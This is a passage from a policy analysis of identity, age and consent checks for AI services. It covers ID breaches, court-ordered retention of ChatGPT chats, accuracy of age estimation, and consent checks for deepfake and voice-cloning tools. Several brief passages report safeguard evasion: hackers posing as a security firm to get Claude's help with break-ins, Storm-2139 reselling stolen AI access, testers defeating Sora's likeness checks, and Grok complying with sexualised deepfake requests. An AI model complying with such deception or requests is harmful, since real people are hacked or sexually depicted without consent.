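Discord, a chat service, lost some of its users' identity documents in autumn 2025. These users had sent photos of government ID to appeal decisions about their age, and an outside customer support company reviewed the appeals. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), hackers seeking a ransom broke into that company's systems and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Names, email and IP addresses, support messages and the last four digits of payment cards may also have leaked. According to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID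 photos.

Appeals matter because even a service that estimates age from a face needs a procedure for people whose age it gets wrong, and that procedure tends to involve collecting documents.

A far larger breach followed in 2026 at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) describes a criminal service that sold scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licences. Some scans included infrared and ultraviolet images, which forgers could use to make licences that fool automated readers. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says the intrusion lasted from 4 April to 2 September, whereas Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) says it lasted over a year.

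The IDScan breach shows how much data a single verification company can lose. It is weak evidence of how well AI companies protect documents, because IDScan's customers, according to CyberInsider, include car rental agencies, shops and cannabis dispensaries.

Known leaks at AI services have mostly involved conversations. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found that the AI platform 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed online. More than 144,000 were chat logs containing personal information, though nobody has confirmed that criminals copied them (Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026)).

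Conversations can also reach outside companies without a break-in. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health and legal advice, using a browser modified to match each data transfer to the user action that caused it. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent email addresses, which let a tracker connect a conversation with a person. A verified name would make that connection more reliable.

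The obvious way to reduce the risk from theft is to delete records sooner, and the IDScan case supports this. The company kept every record by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change the setting. Craig Keefner, an analyst quoted by Krebs, says that legislators have focused on requiring checks and neglected deletion. Illinois, for example, requires dispensaries to scan every customer's ID but doesn't limit how long they can keep the image.

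Deleting records does not always protect users, however. Krebs concluded that the thieves were copying scans from IDScan in real time, and no retention period protects a licence that thieves copy during the check. Companies also sometimes break their promises to delete records. Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men, told users that it deleted their verification photos, but in July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 of them, including photos of identity documents.

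### The order to keep deleted chats

A company that wants to delete its users' data may not be allowed to. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence because some might show the chatbot reproducing their work, but OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it.

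In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had not said it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

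The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Nor did it affect business customers with "zero data retention" contracts, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

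OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, set out the terms on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to about ninety web domains that the publishers had listed.

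Meanwhile, the two sides argued about how many older chats the publishers could examine. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion and later asked for 120 million, before settling on 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations related to their work, which would mean 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

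She reasoned that the remaining chats could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. According to the National Law Review, she considered three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting the parties' use of the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

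OpenAI objected that a chat can still be private after the user's name is removed. A man who describes his immigration case and his small town may be easy to recognise. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and within days New York Times reporters identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia. But AOL put its data on the open internet, while the publishers' lawyers received the chats under a judge's supervision.

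OpenAI's first delivery, on 15 December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, according to the publishers' brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had kept deleting chats despite the preservation order. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the main copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling at the start of November.

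The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had nothing to do with newspapers. Yet the classmate might also complain about deletion, as the publishers did, if the provider had erased the only record of who made her picture. Customers with zero data retention had the most reliable protection, but anyone harmed by one of those customers would have found no record either.

Governments can demand records too. In 2022 police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her seventeen-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later went to jail. A warrant requires a judge's approval, which is a safeguard against indiscriminate searches of people's messages, but it doesn't help someone whose private decision the state has made a crime.

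### Adults who must prove their age, and people who can't

About four in five Americans are adults, so checking every user's age mostly burdens people the check is not meant to protect. Discord's plans might reduce that burden. The company said it would recognise most adults automatically from information such as their account's age and their activity. Other users would have to scan their face or upload an ID to avoid the restrictions on teenagers' accounts. Most adults would be spared these checks, but Discord would have to analyse everyone's behaviour.

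Supporters compare online age checks to showing a driver's licence in a bar. A barman normally looks at the licence and hands it back, but an online check can leave a copy. According to Fortune (2026), in a small test Discord ran with an outside verification company, submitted information could be stored for up to seven days. Cryptographic proofs of age would make the comparison much fairer.

Techdirt argues that age verification always ends up as identity verification. New York's anonymity option and California's device signal show that this goes too far, but the warning is fair for systems that require identity documents whenever an age estimate fails.

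A 2023 survey by the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement suggested that about 2.6 million adult American citizens had no government photo ID and that many more had no current driver's licence. The survey covered only citizens, so it left out undocumented immigrants, who may have particular reason to ask a chatbot about the law and to avoid giving it their name.

In China, people need identification to get a phone number, so asking for a number instead of a document can still exclude those without identification. Face scans can estimate age without papers, but they require a camera and a willingness to be scanned. Offering a choice of methods therefore excludes fewer people than requiring a single document. The exclusion argument is strongest against rules that demand a real identity, because an age estimate can't establish who someone is.

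From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two of the country's most popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012, finding that it discouraged lawful speech, exposed users' data to theft and shut out foreigners who had no resident registration number. The rule applied to public posts, so requiring people to register before asking a private question would arguably intrude further.

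### Anonymous speech in American law

The US Constitution protects much anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

Chatbot users are readers as well as speakers, so an older case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), is at least as relevant. The Court struck down a law under which the post office withheld foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices thought people would hesitate to put their names to such a request. A law requiring everyone to register before asking a chatbot about communism would raise much the same problem.

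Courts can override this right and order a website to identify an anonymous user, though many first require the person suing to produce evidence of a real claim. The classmate could use this procedure to identify the student. It identifies one suspect after a complaint, whereas China's rule identifies every user in advance. However, the procedure fails if the provider never knew who the student was.

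*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made age checks easier to defend. The Texas law requires age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Courts had previously applied strict scrutiny to comparable laws, requiring the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. The Supreme Court voted six to three to apply the more lenient intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

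Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states' power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age. He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid the check, so the burden on them is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny. She pointed out that people who verify their age online give a website information about themselves and their viewing habits, and cannot know where it will end up.

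The majority's reasoning in *Paxton* fits sexual image tools such as those covered by Texas's HB 581. It is harder to apply to general chatbots, because children have a constitutional right to most of what a chatbot might tell them about medicine or politics. In 2011 the Court refused to let California ban the sale of violent video games to minors, and *Paxton* did not overrule that decision. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

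States will answer that laws like New York's regulate how a product behaves, such as whether it flatters children, and not the information it provides. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Either way, *Paxton* concerned proof of age and gives little support to a law requiring every adult to register a name.

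### Necessity in European law

European law addresses the same dispute through data minimisation. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. To keep children away from a companion chatbot, a provider needs to know only whether a user is above or below an age limit, not the user's name or date of birth. The EDPB applied this reasoning in a February 2025 statement, saying that age checks should not give companies additional ways to identify, locate, profile or track people.

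Data protection authorities accept some checks on users but object to collecting more data than a check requires. When Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, one of its complaints was that OpenAI did not verify users' ages.

A requirement to log every user's activity would be harder to defend in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies store records of everyone's calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. The directive covered people with no connection to any crime, but it did not require companies to store what people said. A law requiring AI providers to keep every prompt would go further by storing the content of conversations.

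The Court has since allowed narrower record-keeping. In April 2024 it accepted that a member state may require internet companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections, so that the authorities can find people suspected of even minor offences such as illegal downloading. The companies must store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

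The decision concerned internet access companies, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot provider may have to keep. Its reasoning would favour recording who holds an account over recording what that person asked. If the classmate had other evidence that an account was used to make the picture, she could then learn who holds it without the provider having to keep everyone's questions.

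## Do identity and age checks reach the people who misuse models?

Recording who holds an account helps the classmate only if the record leads to the person who made the picture. Most of the checks that US laws now require of chatbots are age checks, and the student, who is nineteen, would pass an ordinary one without lying.

### How the checks work

The simplest check uses a phone number. The provider texts a code to the number and the user types it in, which proves only that the user could read messages sent there at that moment. The provider learns the number, while the phone company may know the subscriber's name. Britain and the United States let people buy prepaid SIM cards without registering, so phone companies there may have no name on record for the number.

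For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The software then compares the photo on the document with a live selfie, so that a child can't simply use a parent's licence. ChatGPT uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the document must show the user's name, photo and date of birth, but the user may cover the document number. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

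Image generators have made photographs of documents less trustworthy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people altering images of identity documents by chatting with an image generator. They recommend relying on authenticated records for important decisions. The chip in a modern passport holds one such record, because the issuing state has digitally signed its data.

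Facial age estimation needs no document. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service compares the estimate with its age limit and can then delete the photo. This differs from face recognition, which compares two photos to check whether they show the same person. The company sees the user's face without learning their name, and some systems run entirely on the user's device.

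OpenAI first tries to predict users' ages from their behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the age of the account, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use and the age the user gave. The company's help page adds the general topics users discuss. If the system is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for teenagers. Users don't have to upload anything for this prediction, but the company has to analyse how they use their accounts. Those who object can verify their age with Persona, where that option is available, by showing their face or identity papers, and OpenAI then stops predicting it.

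A device can also send an age signal, as California will require from January, but the signal doesn't show who is using the device. Eichen and Leong expect app developers will mostly just receive the signal and attach it to the user's account.

### Proving age and nothing else

A cryptographic proof of age discloses less than any of these methods. Suppose a phone stores its owner's date of birth and a trusted issuer's digital signature vouching for that date. When a website asks, the phone proves that it holds a date of birth at least eighteen years ago and the issuer's valid signature on that date. The website can check the proof without learning the date or the signature. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. Because the phone mixes fresh random numbers into each proof, two websites can't compare proofs to discover that they have the same visitor.

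The EU has built an age verification app around this technique, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks*. In a demonstration that Biometric Update describes, the user scanned a passport and took a video selfie, and the app compared the two on the phone. Each country can choose whether the app proves that someone is over 15, 16 or 18.

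Commission president Ursula von der Leyen declared the app "technically ready" on 15 April 2026 (Duball, *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come*). Two weeks later the European Commission (2026) recommended that countries roll it out quickly, either on its own or inside the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official credentials that every member state must offer by the end of 2026. Inside Privacy gives the same target date for age verification. The first countries to deploy the app include France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Spain, according to the AVP Association, a trade body for age-check companies.

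PPC Land objects that the plan depends on 27 national administrations and reaches only people who install the app and use it when asked. Because the app is voluntary, a chatbot provider will still need another method for people who don't use it. The proof also shows only that the phone holds a valid credential, so a child can pass the check if an adult unlocks the phone for them.

### Accuracy near the age limit

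A date of birth from a genuine document shows whether a user meets the age limit. An estimate from a face is much less certain for people close to the limit, so services often add a margin. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, which some shops use for alcohol, anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove they are at least 18.

The US standards institute, NIST, has measured how well software can apply such a policy. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated until August 2025) gives results for 33 algorithms on photos from immigration offices. The best algorithm wrongly judged 1.9 percent of seventeen-year-olds to be 25 or older, and the worst misjudged 52.2 percent. Among fourteen-year-olds, the error rates ranged from 0.1 to 24.6 percent. A law that merely requires "facial age estimation" could therefore produce very different results depending on which product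 the provider buys.

The margin protects children but sends many young adults to a second check. With a margin of 25, the algorithm that did best on seventeen-year-olds sent 14 percent of adults to a second check. Raising the margin to 28 reduced its errors on seventeen-year-olds to 0.7 percent but increased the share of adults checked again to 19 percent. NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight in these averages, so they understate the share of adults that a service with young users would have to check again. At a margin of 25, the same algorithm would have sent about nine in ten twenty-year-olds to a second check.

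Errors also vary with sex and place of birth. One otherwise strong algorithm passed 17 percent of seventeen-year-old girls born in East Africa, but no boys of that age born in Eastern Europe.

These figures come from ordinary official photos, and Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the camera. The figures therefore show how often the software misjudges people who aren't trying to deceive it, which is only part of what a provider needs to know about misuse.

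Without a margin, the results are much worse. In an Australian government-funded trial, six companies' systems had to decide whether users were at least sixteen. On average, they passed 73 percent of fifteen-year-olds and 38 percent of thirteen-year-olds, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). They also wrongly rejected 8.5 percent of sixteen-year-olds according to the report's text, or 13.9 percent according to its table. The averages exclude two other companies because their systems did so badly. The trial's organisers advise services to send anyone within two or three years of the limit to another check.

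Age-estimation software is getting more accurate. According to Biometric Update, the lowest error rate for seventeen-year-olds under Challenge 25 fell from 4.7 percent in May 2024 to 1.7 percent in May 2026. The later figure comes from its article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

The best available error rate for predicting age from behaviour comes from inside OpenAI. Its system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, according to The Decoder, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate would miss about 12 million of them. OpenAI has nevertheless extended its use of the system. In August 2026 it began applying ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language, to every user under eighteen whom it can detect, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026).

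### One million invented users

A classifier that is right about most people can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose, for example, that a hypothetical service has one million users, of whom 5 percent are minors. If its classifier catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults, it flags 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults.

The age check flags 45,000 of the 50,000 minors and misses the other 5,000. It also flags 47,500 of the 950,000 adults. More than half of the flagged accounts belong to adults because adults outnumber minors nineteen to one, so even a small error rate flags many of them.

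In general, the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of minors among all users, *d* is the share of minors the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of adults it wrongly flags. The table shows how this share changes for the same invented service.

| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors among flagged accounts |
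|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 90% | 5% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 90% | 10% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 32% |
| 98% | 10% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 95,000 | 34% |

A provider can usually catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it then flags more adults too. Going from the second row to the last would protect another 4,000 minors and inconvenience another 47,500 adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged adults. They may not care if they only lose romantic role play, but if they have to send in their passports, the service will collect tens of thousands of documents from people it was never meant to restrict. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who had to give more personal details to get out of the teenage version.

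How often a flag is correct depends as much on the mix of users as on the software. On a homework service where half the users are minors, the classifier in the second row would be correct for about 95 percent of the accounts it flagged.

None of the rows covers abusers. If the nineteen-year-old student were among the wrongly flagged adults, he could show his licence and continue.

### Does a name deter people?

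A provider can deter users only by convincing them that someone could and would identify them. The best-known test of this is South Korea's real-name rule for large websites, which began in 2007. Posters could still use nicknames, but the police could find out who they were.

The rule seems to have had a small effect. According to the country's communications regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of posts in 2007 to 13 percent a year later. Daegon Cho (2011), in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, found somewhat better results in posts on a leading discussion forum, where participation dropped at first but recovered, and swearing and similar behaviour declined, especially among the heaviest users. Both are comparisons over time, so other changes in the same years may explain part of the difference.

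The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had decreased meaningfully, and it noted that users had moved to foreign websites. In 2009 Google had turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than check names, but Koreans could still post by choosing another country in their settings. Users of generative AI can similarly avoid identity checks if they are able to run a model themselves.

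It's hard to say whether having to give his name would deter the student more than it deterred rude commenters in Seoul. He has more to lose, since sharing a fake nude is a crime in many places. But he makes the picture in private and may assume the classmate will never see it, while a comment is public from the start. A borrowed or bought account weakens deterrence most directly, because the name on it isn't his.

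### Tracing someone afterwards

Tracing works even on people who weren't deterred, but only if the picture can be linked to an account and the account to a person. A car's number plate similarly identifies the owner, who may not have been driving, but the police can ask him who was. If the student used his father's phone number, the father can probably tell them who used it.

An identity check on an account holder doesn't lead to the person misusing the model if the account holder doesn't know that person. In 2024 Microsoft discovered a group, which it calls Storm-2139, that had obtained paying customers' credentials for its AI services. The group bypassed safeguards and resold access to people who made harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. Even a thorough check of the customers' identities would have led investigators to the victims of the theft. Microsoft later named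 four alleged members, whom it found by investigating and suing the group.

Identity checks are therefore most useful for tracing people like the student, who act on impulse and use their own accounts. This benefit matters because a classmate with no particular skill can do a great deal of harm. The checks are least useful against someone who sells abuse as a business, because he can afford to buy accounts and has a reason to plan ahead.

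### Keeping banned users out

A provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but the owner may open another within minutes. Identity checks make this harder by limiting how many accounts each person can open. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify with a government ID before using some advanced models through its API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

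Someone who buys accounts can evade a ban for as long as he keeps paying, so the check mainly raises his costs. A borrowed account gives him one more chance, but its owner may lose access when the provider bans it, which gives people a reason not to lend their accounts.

The provider also needs to recognise a banned user who returns. ChatGPT's age check would help little with this, because many people share the same date of birth.

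A provider can impose a lasting ban without knowing who the user is, though. Germany's electronic identity card can create a different pseudonym for each service, which stays the same whenever the holder returns. A provider could ban that pseudonym, and the ban would last until the holder got a new card.

### Vetting customers for models that can hack

Some companies check customers more closely before giving them access to models with strong hacking abilities, although no general law requires it. A defender looking for flaws in their own network can need the same help as an attacker breaking into someone else's, so the provider can't always tell them apart from a prompt.

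OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individual security professionals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Unlike ordinary registration, this kind of vetting covers what customers do as well as who they are. Anyone who doesn't pass keeps the more restricted version.

A case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows why the customer's occupation matters. Hackers the company linked to the Chinese state had posed as employees of a legitimate security firm to persuade its model Claude to help with computer break-ins. Claude could not check their claim, but a vetting team could have telephoned the firm.

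So far, the companies' reports document monitoring better than vetting, and they give little evidence of how well vetting works. OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive users between early 2024 and October 2025. That figure counts groups caught after they had started using its models, so it doesn't measure how many attackers an identity check would have turned away. Anthropic likewise found the hackers by noticing suspicious activity, then spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

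Vetting suits a few thousand professional customers who have employers and reputations. A provider could hardly vet everyone who wants to generate an image, and even among professionals, vetting disadvantages independent researchers, who may have no firm to vouch for them. It also can't stop someone who steals a vetted company's credentials, as the Storm-2139 case shows.

### Why a proof of age can't trace an offender

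The student could present a valid cryptographic proof that he is over eighteen and then use the model to undress his classmate in a photo. If she complained, the provider could confirm that an adult had used the account, but it could not use the proof to identify him. The technique is designed to hide which credential produced a proof, because a website that could work that out could also recognise the same person elsewhere.

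An age check loses much of its privacy if companies also use it to make individuals traceable. In the Australian trial, some companies were building tools that would let police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age. According to Biometric Update, the trial's preliminary findings warned that this could lead to "unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data".

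Tracing people requires someone to store a link between an account and a person, though a provider could limit this to users who edit photos of real people. Cryptographers have also designed credentials that let a user prove he is an adult without revealing his name to the website. The proof includes his name in encrypted form, and only a separate body, such as one supervised by a court, has the key. If a person in an edited photo complains, that body can decrypt the name in the one proof linked to that photo.

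This would expose far fewer people than a register of all users. But everyone would have to trust the holder of the key, and the website would have to keep the sealed proofs. Each proof would contain the name of the credential's owner, so if the student had borrowed his father's phone, the court would learn the father's name.

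## Can a provider know that the depicted person agreed?

A court can use a sealed proof to identify who requested the picture, but the proof contains no information about whether the classmate agreed to it. The service can question the student at the keyboard, but it can't question her because she isn't there. If he ticks a box marked "I have permission from everyone in this photo", that doesn't prove she agreed.

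A provider also can't tell from the wording of a request whether the depicted person agreed. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations on X in which Grok complied with requests for intimate images. One reader sorted them by phrasing and found 57 in which the user wrote as the person in the photo and 1,469 in which the user wrote about someone else. Most requests in the larger group probably lacked the depicted person's consent, but a few users may have been asking on behalf of a willing partner, and anyone can write "me" above a stranger's picture. The study therefore treats phrasing as a rough guide and draws no conclusion about any single case.

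### The same photo under three laws

The table shows what happens in China, the EU and Texas if the student asks first for the nude and then for the astronaut. Texas's HB 581 comes closest of any state law to requiring proof of consent.

| | China | European Union | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude, general image service | Must block it as illegal content, whether or not she agrees | Needs reasonable and adequate safeguards against it | Exempt from HB 581 if it bans such images and takes technical steps |
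| Nude, dedicated tool | Illegal | Lawful only with her explicit consent | Must "ensure" that she is an adult and consented |
| Astronaut | Must prompt him to get her consent | Outside the ban | Outside HB 581 |
| Student's liability | To her, if he uses or publishes the picture | Under national law, mainly if he shares it | Under separate laws on sexual deepfakes |
| Provider's liability | To the regulator for poor review; to her if it ignores her notice | Fines if its safeguards were inadequate or it lacked consent | Attorney general may sue, but no sum is set for missing consent |

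Several of these cells are less certain than they look. CNA's *China's top court posts guidelines on deepfakes, AI disputes* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's summary that people may not "create or distribute" recognisable replicas without consent, but the court's own article on faces may not cover a picture that the student keeps and does not share. It is also unclear whether a provider "should have known" what users were doing if it showed the consent prompt and then ignored every sign that they were lying.

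In Europe, the hard question is what evidence the maker of a dedicated tool must keep to show that the depicted person consented. Silvia Semenzin, the researcher on digital violence, told Tech Policy Press that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims needn't prove they refused. The ban comes close to requiring this of the maker of a dedicated tool. If the student were tried for a crime, prosecutors would still normally have to prove that the depicted person had not agreed.

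In Texas, a company that relied on the student's false tick could hardly claim to have "ensured" anything.

Wu and colleagues report that on 11 June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, applying ordinary privacy law, found that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. The finding makes the companies, and not just their users, responsible for consent. Both companies promised quarterly reports and yearly outside audits, and the commissioner reserved judgement on whether these would work.

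### Taking the user's word

The simplest design is a declaration. The user uploads a photo or recording and ticks a box stating that the depicted person agreed, and the provider stores the statement with the account. This requires no new data about the depicted person. It may also help her lawyer, since a user who ticked the box can't easily claim that he never thought about consent. But the provider doesn't verify the statement, so there is no error rate to measure.

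Voice-cloning services have relied heavily on the customer's word. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only had the customer tick a box. A fifth, Resemble AI, required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Only Descript's safeguard held up fairly well. It required the customer to record a set consent statement in the voice to be cloned, so a customer without consent would have to fake the statement with another cloning service.

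OpenAI's video app Sora also adopted a declaration. By March 2026, users could animate photos of family and friends after attesting that everyone in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company applied stricter content filters to these videos than to those made with its verified likenesses, and still stricter ones if anyone in the photo looked young. It is sensible to allow less when the evidence of consent is weak. Under these rules, the student could have made his astronaut video, but the filters were meant to stop the other one.

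### Refusing without asking

A provider that refuses every sexual edit of a real person doesn't need to find out whether that person agreed. Software screens the prompt, checks whether the uploaded image shows a real person, and examines the result before the user sees it. The provider needs no file on the depicted person, who doesn't have to do anything or even know that the service exists.

This design turns away adults who want such pictures of themselves, and it lets through some requests it should block. Tech Policy Press reported in June 2026 that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women despite X's technical blocks. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) concede that no provider can rule out users getting around its safeguards. They wanted the EU to punish only providers without adequate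 safeguards, which is roughly what it did.

Refusal is still the best available design for the classmate, because every alternative depends on someone contacting her first. It also turns away a fairly small group of consenting adults, who can use a dedicated service where the law allows one.

It does nothing about the fake arrest photo, though. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted image, video and audio tools to get consent for any content showing a real person, except in art and satire, and the EU's ban does not go that far. ByteDance has gone further on its Jimeng platform, which in February 2026 stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as reference material for the video model Seedance 2.0, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Such a rule blocks both the arrest photo and the astronaut.

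Pan Tianhong, who founded a Chinese tech media company, uploaded a photo of his face and got back a video with a voice almost identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording. A consent check triggered by voice uploads would not have run.

### A live face or a spoken sentence

In the next design, the depicted person herself looks into a camera or reads a sentence aloud, and software compares her with the uploaded material.

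*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for a Turkish voice-cloning service. The speaker has fifteen minutes to read aloud, in the browser, a sentence picked at random from about three million. Speech recognition software checks the words. A second program turns the reading and the uploaded recordings into lists of numbers that describe how each voice sounds, then scores their similarity. A score of at least 0.45 passes. Because the sentence is new each time, nobody can pass by playing an old recording, the method that worked against Resemble AI.

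Tests on recordings of 13 consenting speakers gave a false rejection rate of 0.5 percent and a false acceptance rate of 0.45 percent. The false acceptance rate is based on 2,460 pairs of recordings from different speakers, but only 84 same-speaker pairs were available for the false rejection rate. One rejection among 84 would be 1.2 percent, so the 0.5 percent figure must be some kind of interpolation. Thirteen speakers are also too few to show how often one sister would be accepted as another.

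These figures are for people using their own voices, but an attacker would use a clone. Saygili and colleagues report that even their quick clones, made from a short sample, score about 0.65 against real recordings of the same speaker. If the consent check uses the same scale, a clone from another company could read out the random sentence and pass comfortably. The service refuses to synthesise any sentence currently serving as a challenge, but it can't stop other companies' services from synthesising it.

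The live check applies only to "professional" clones, which the service trains on one to five minutes of speech. ElevenLabs' *Get PVC verification captcha* documents a voice test for that company's professional clones too. Quick clones from Alania-2 still need only the customer's statement, a gap that Saygili and colleagues acknowledge and plan to close. The weaker check therefore applies to the tool that a fraudster with ten seconds of someone's voice would choose.

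Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that the speaker read a sentence of about twenty words that gives consent and names the model, and that the system use that recording as the sample to clone. The provider then doesn't have to match the consenting voice to a separate upload, and it holds one recording instead of two. A faked recording would defeat this check, but making one requires already having a clone of the speaker's voice.

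For faces, the best-known test was Sora, which gave the depicted person more control than any other documented product. When the app launched in September 2025, a user could scan her face, pass a liveness check (a test that a live person is in front of the camera) and decide who else could put her in videos. OpenAI first called the resulting likeness a "cameo" and later a "character". The user could see and delete every video that included her character, even other people's drafts. She could also bar embarrassing situations or withdraw access altogether.

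Sora's face check at enrolment was weak proof of identity. Reality Defender told Time (2025) that it had bypassed the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours. The company sells deepfake detection, so it has an interest in the result, but the method it described used off-the-shelf tools. Checking faces at enrolment also doesn't protect people whom the model can already depict. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without opting in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its filters.

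OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. The closure is weak evidence of whether the app's consent controls worked, because Disney, which had licensed its characters to Sora, said OpenAI was shifting its priorities.

Google's avatars are for the account owner, who records a live selfie and voice. On YouTube, nobody else can use the avatar to make original videos. If the selfie is genuine, the user is the depicted person, so Google doesn't have to establish an absent person's consent. The student could use this feature to put himself in a spacesuit, but he couldn't use it to put his classmate in one.

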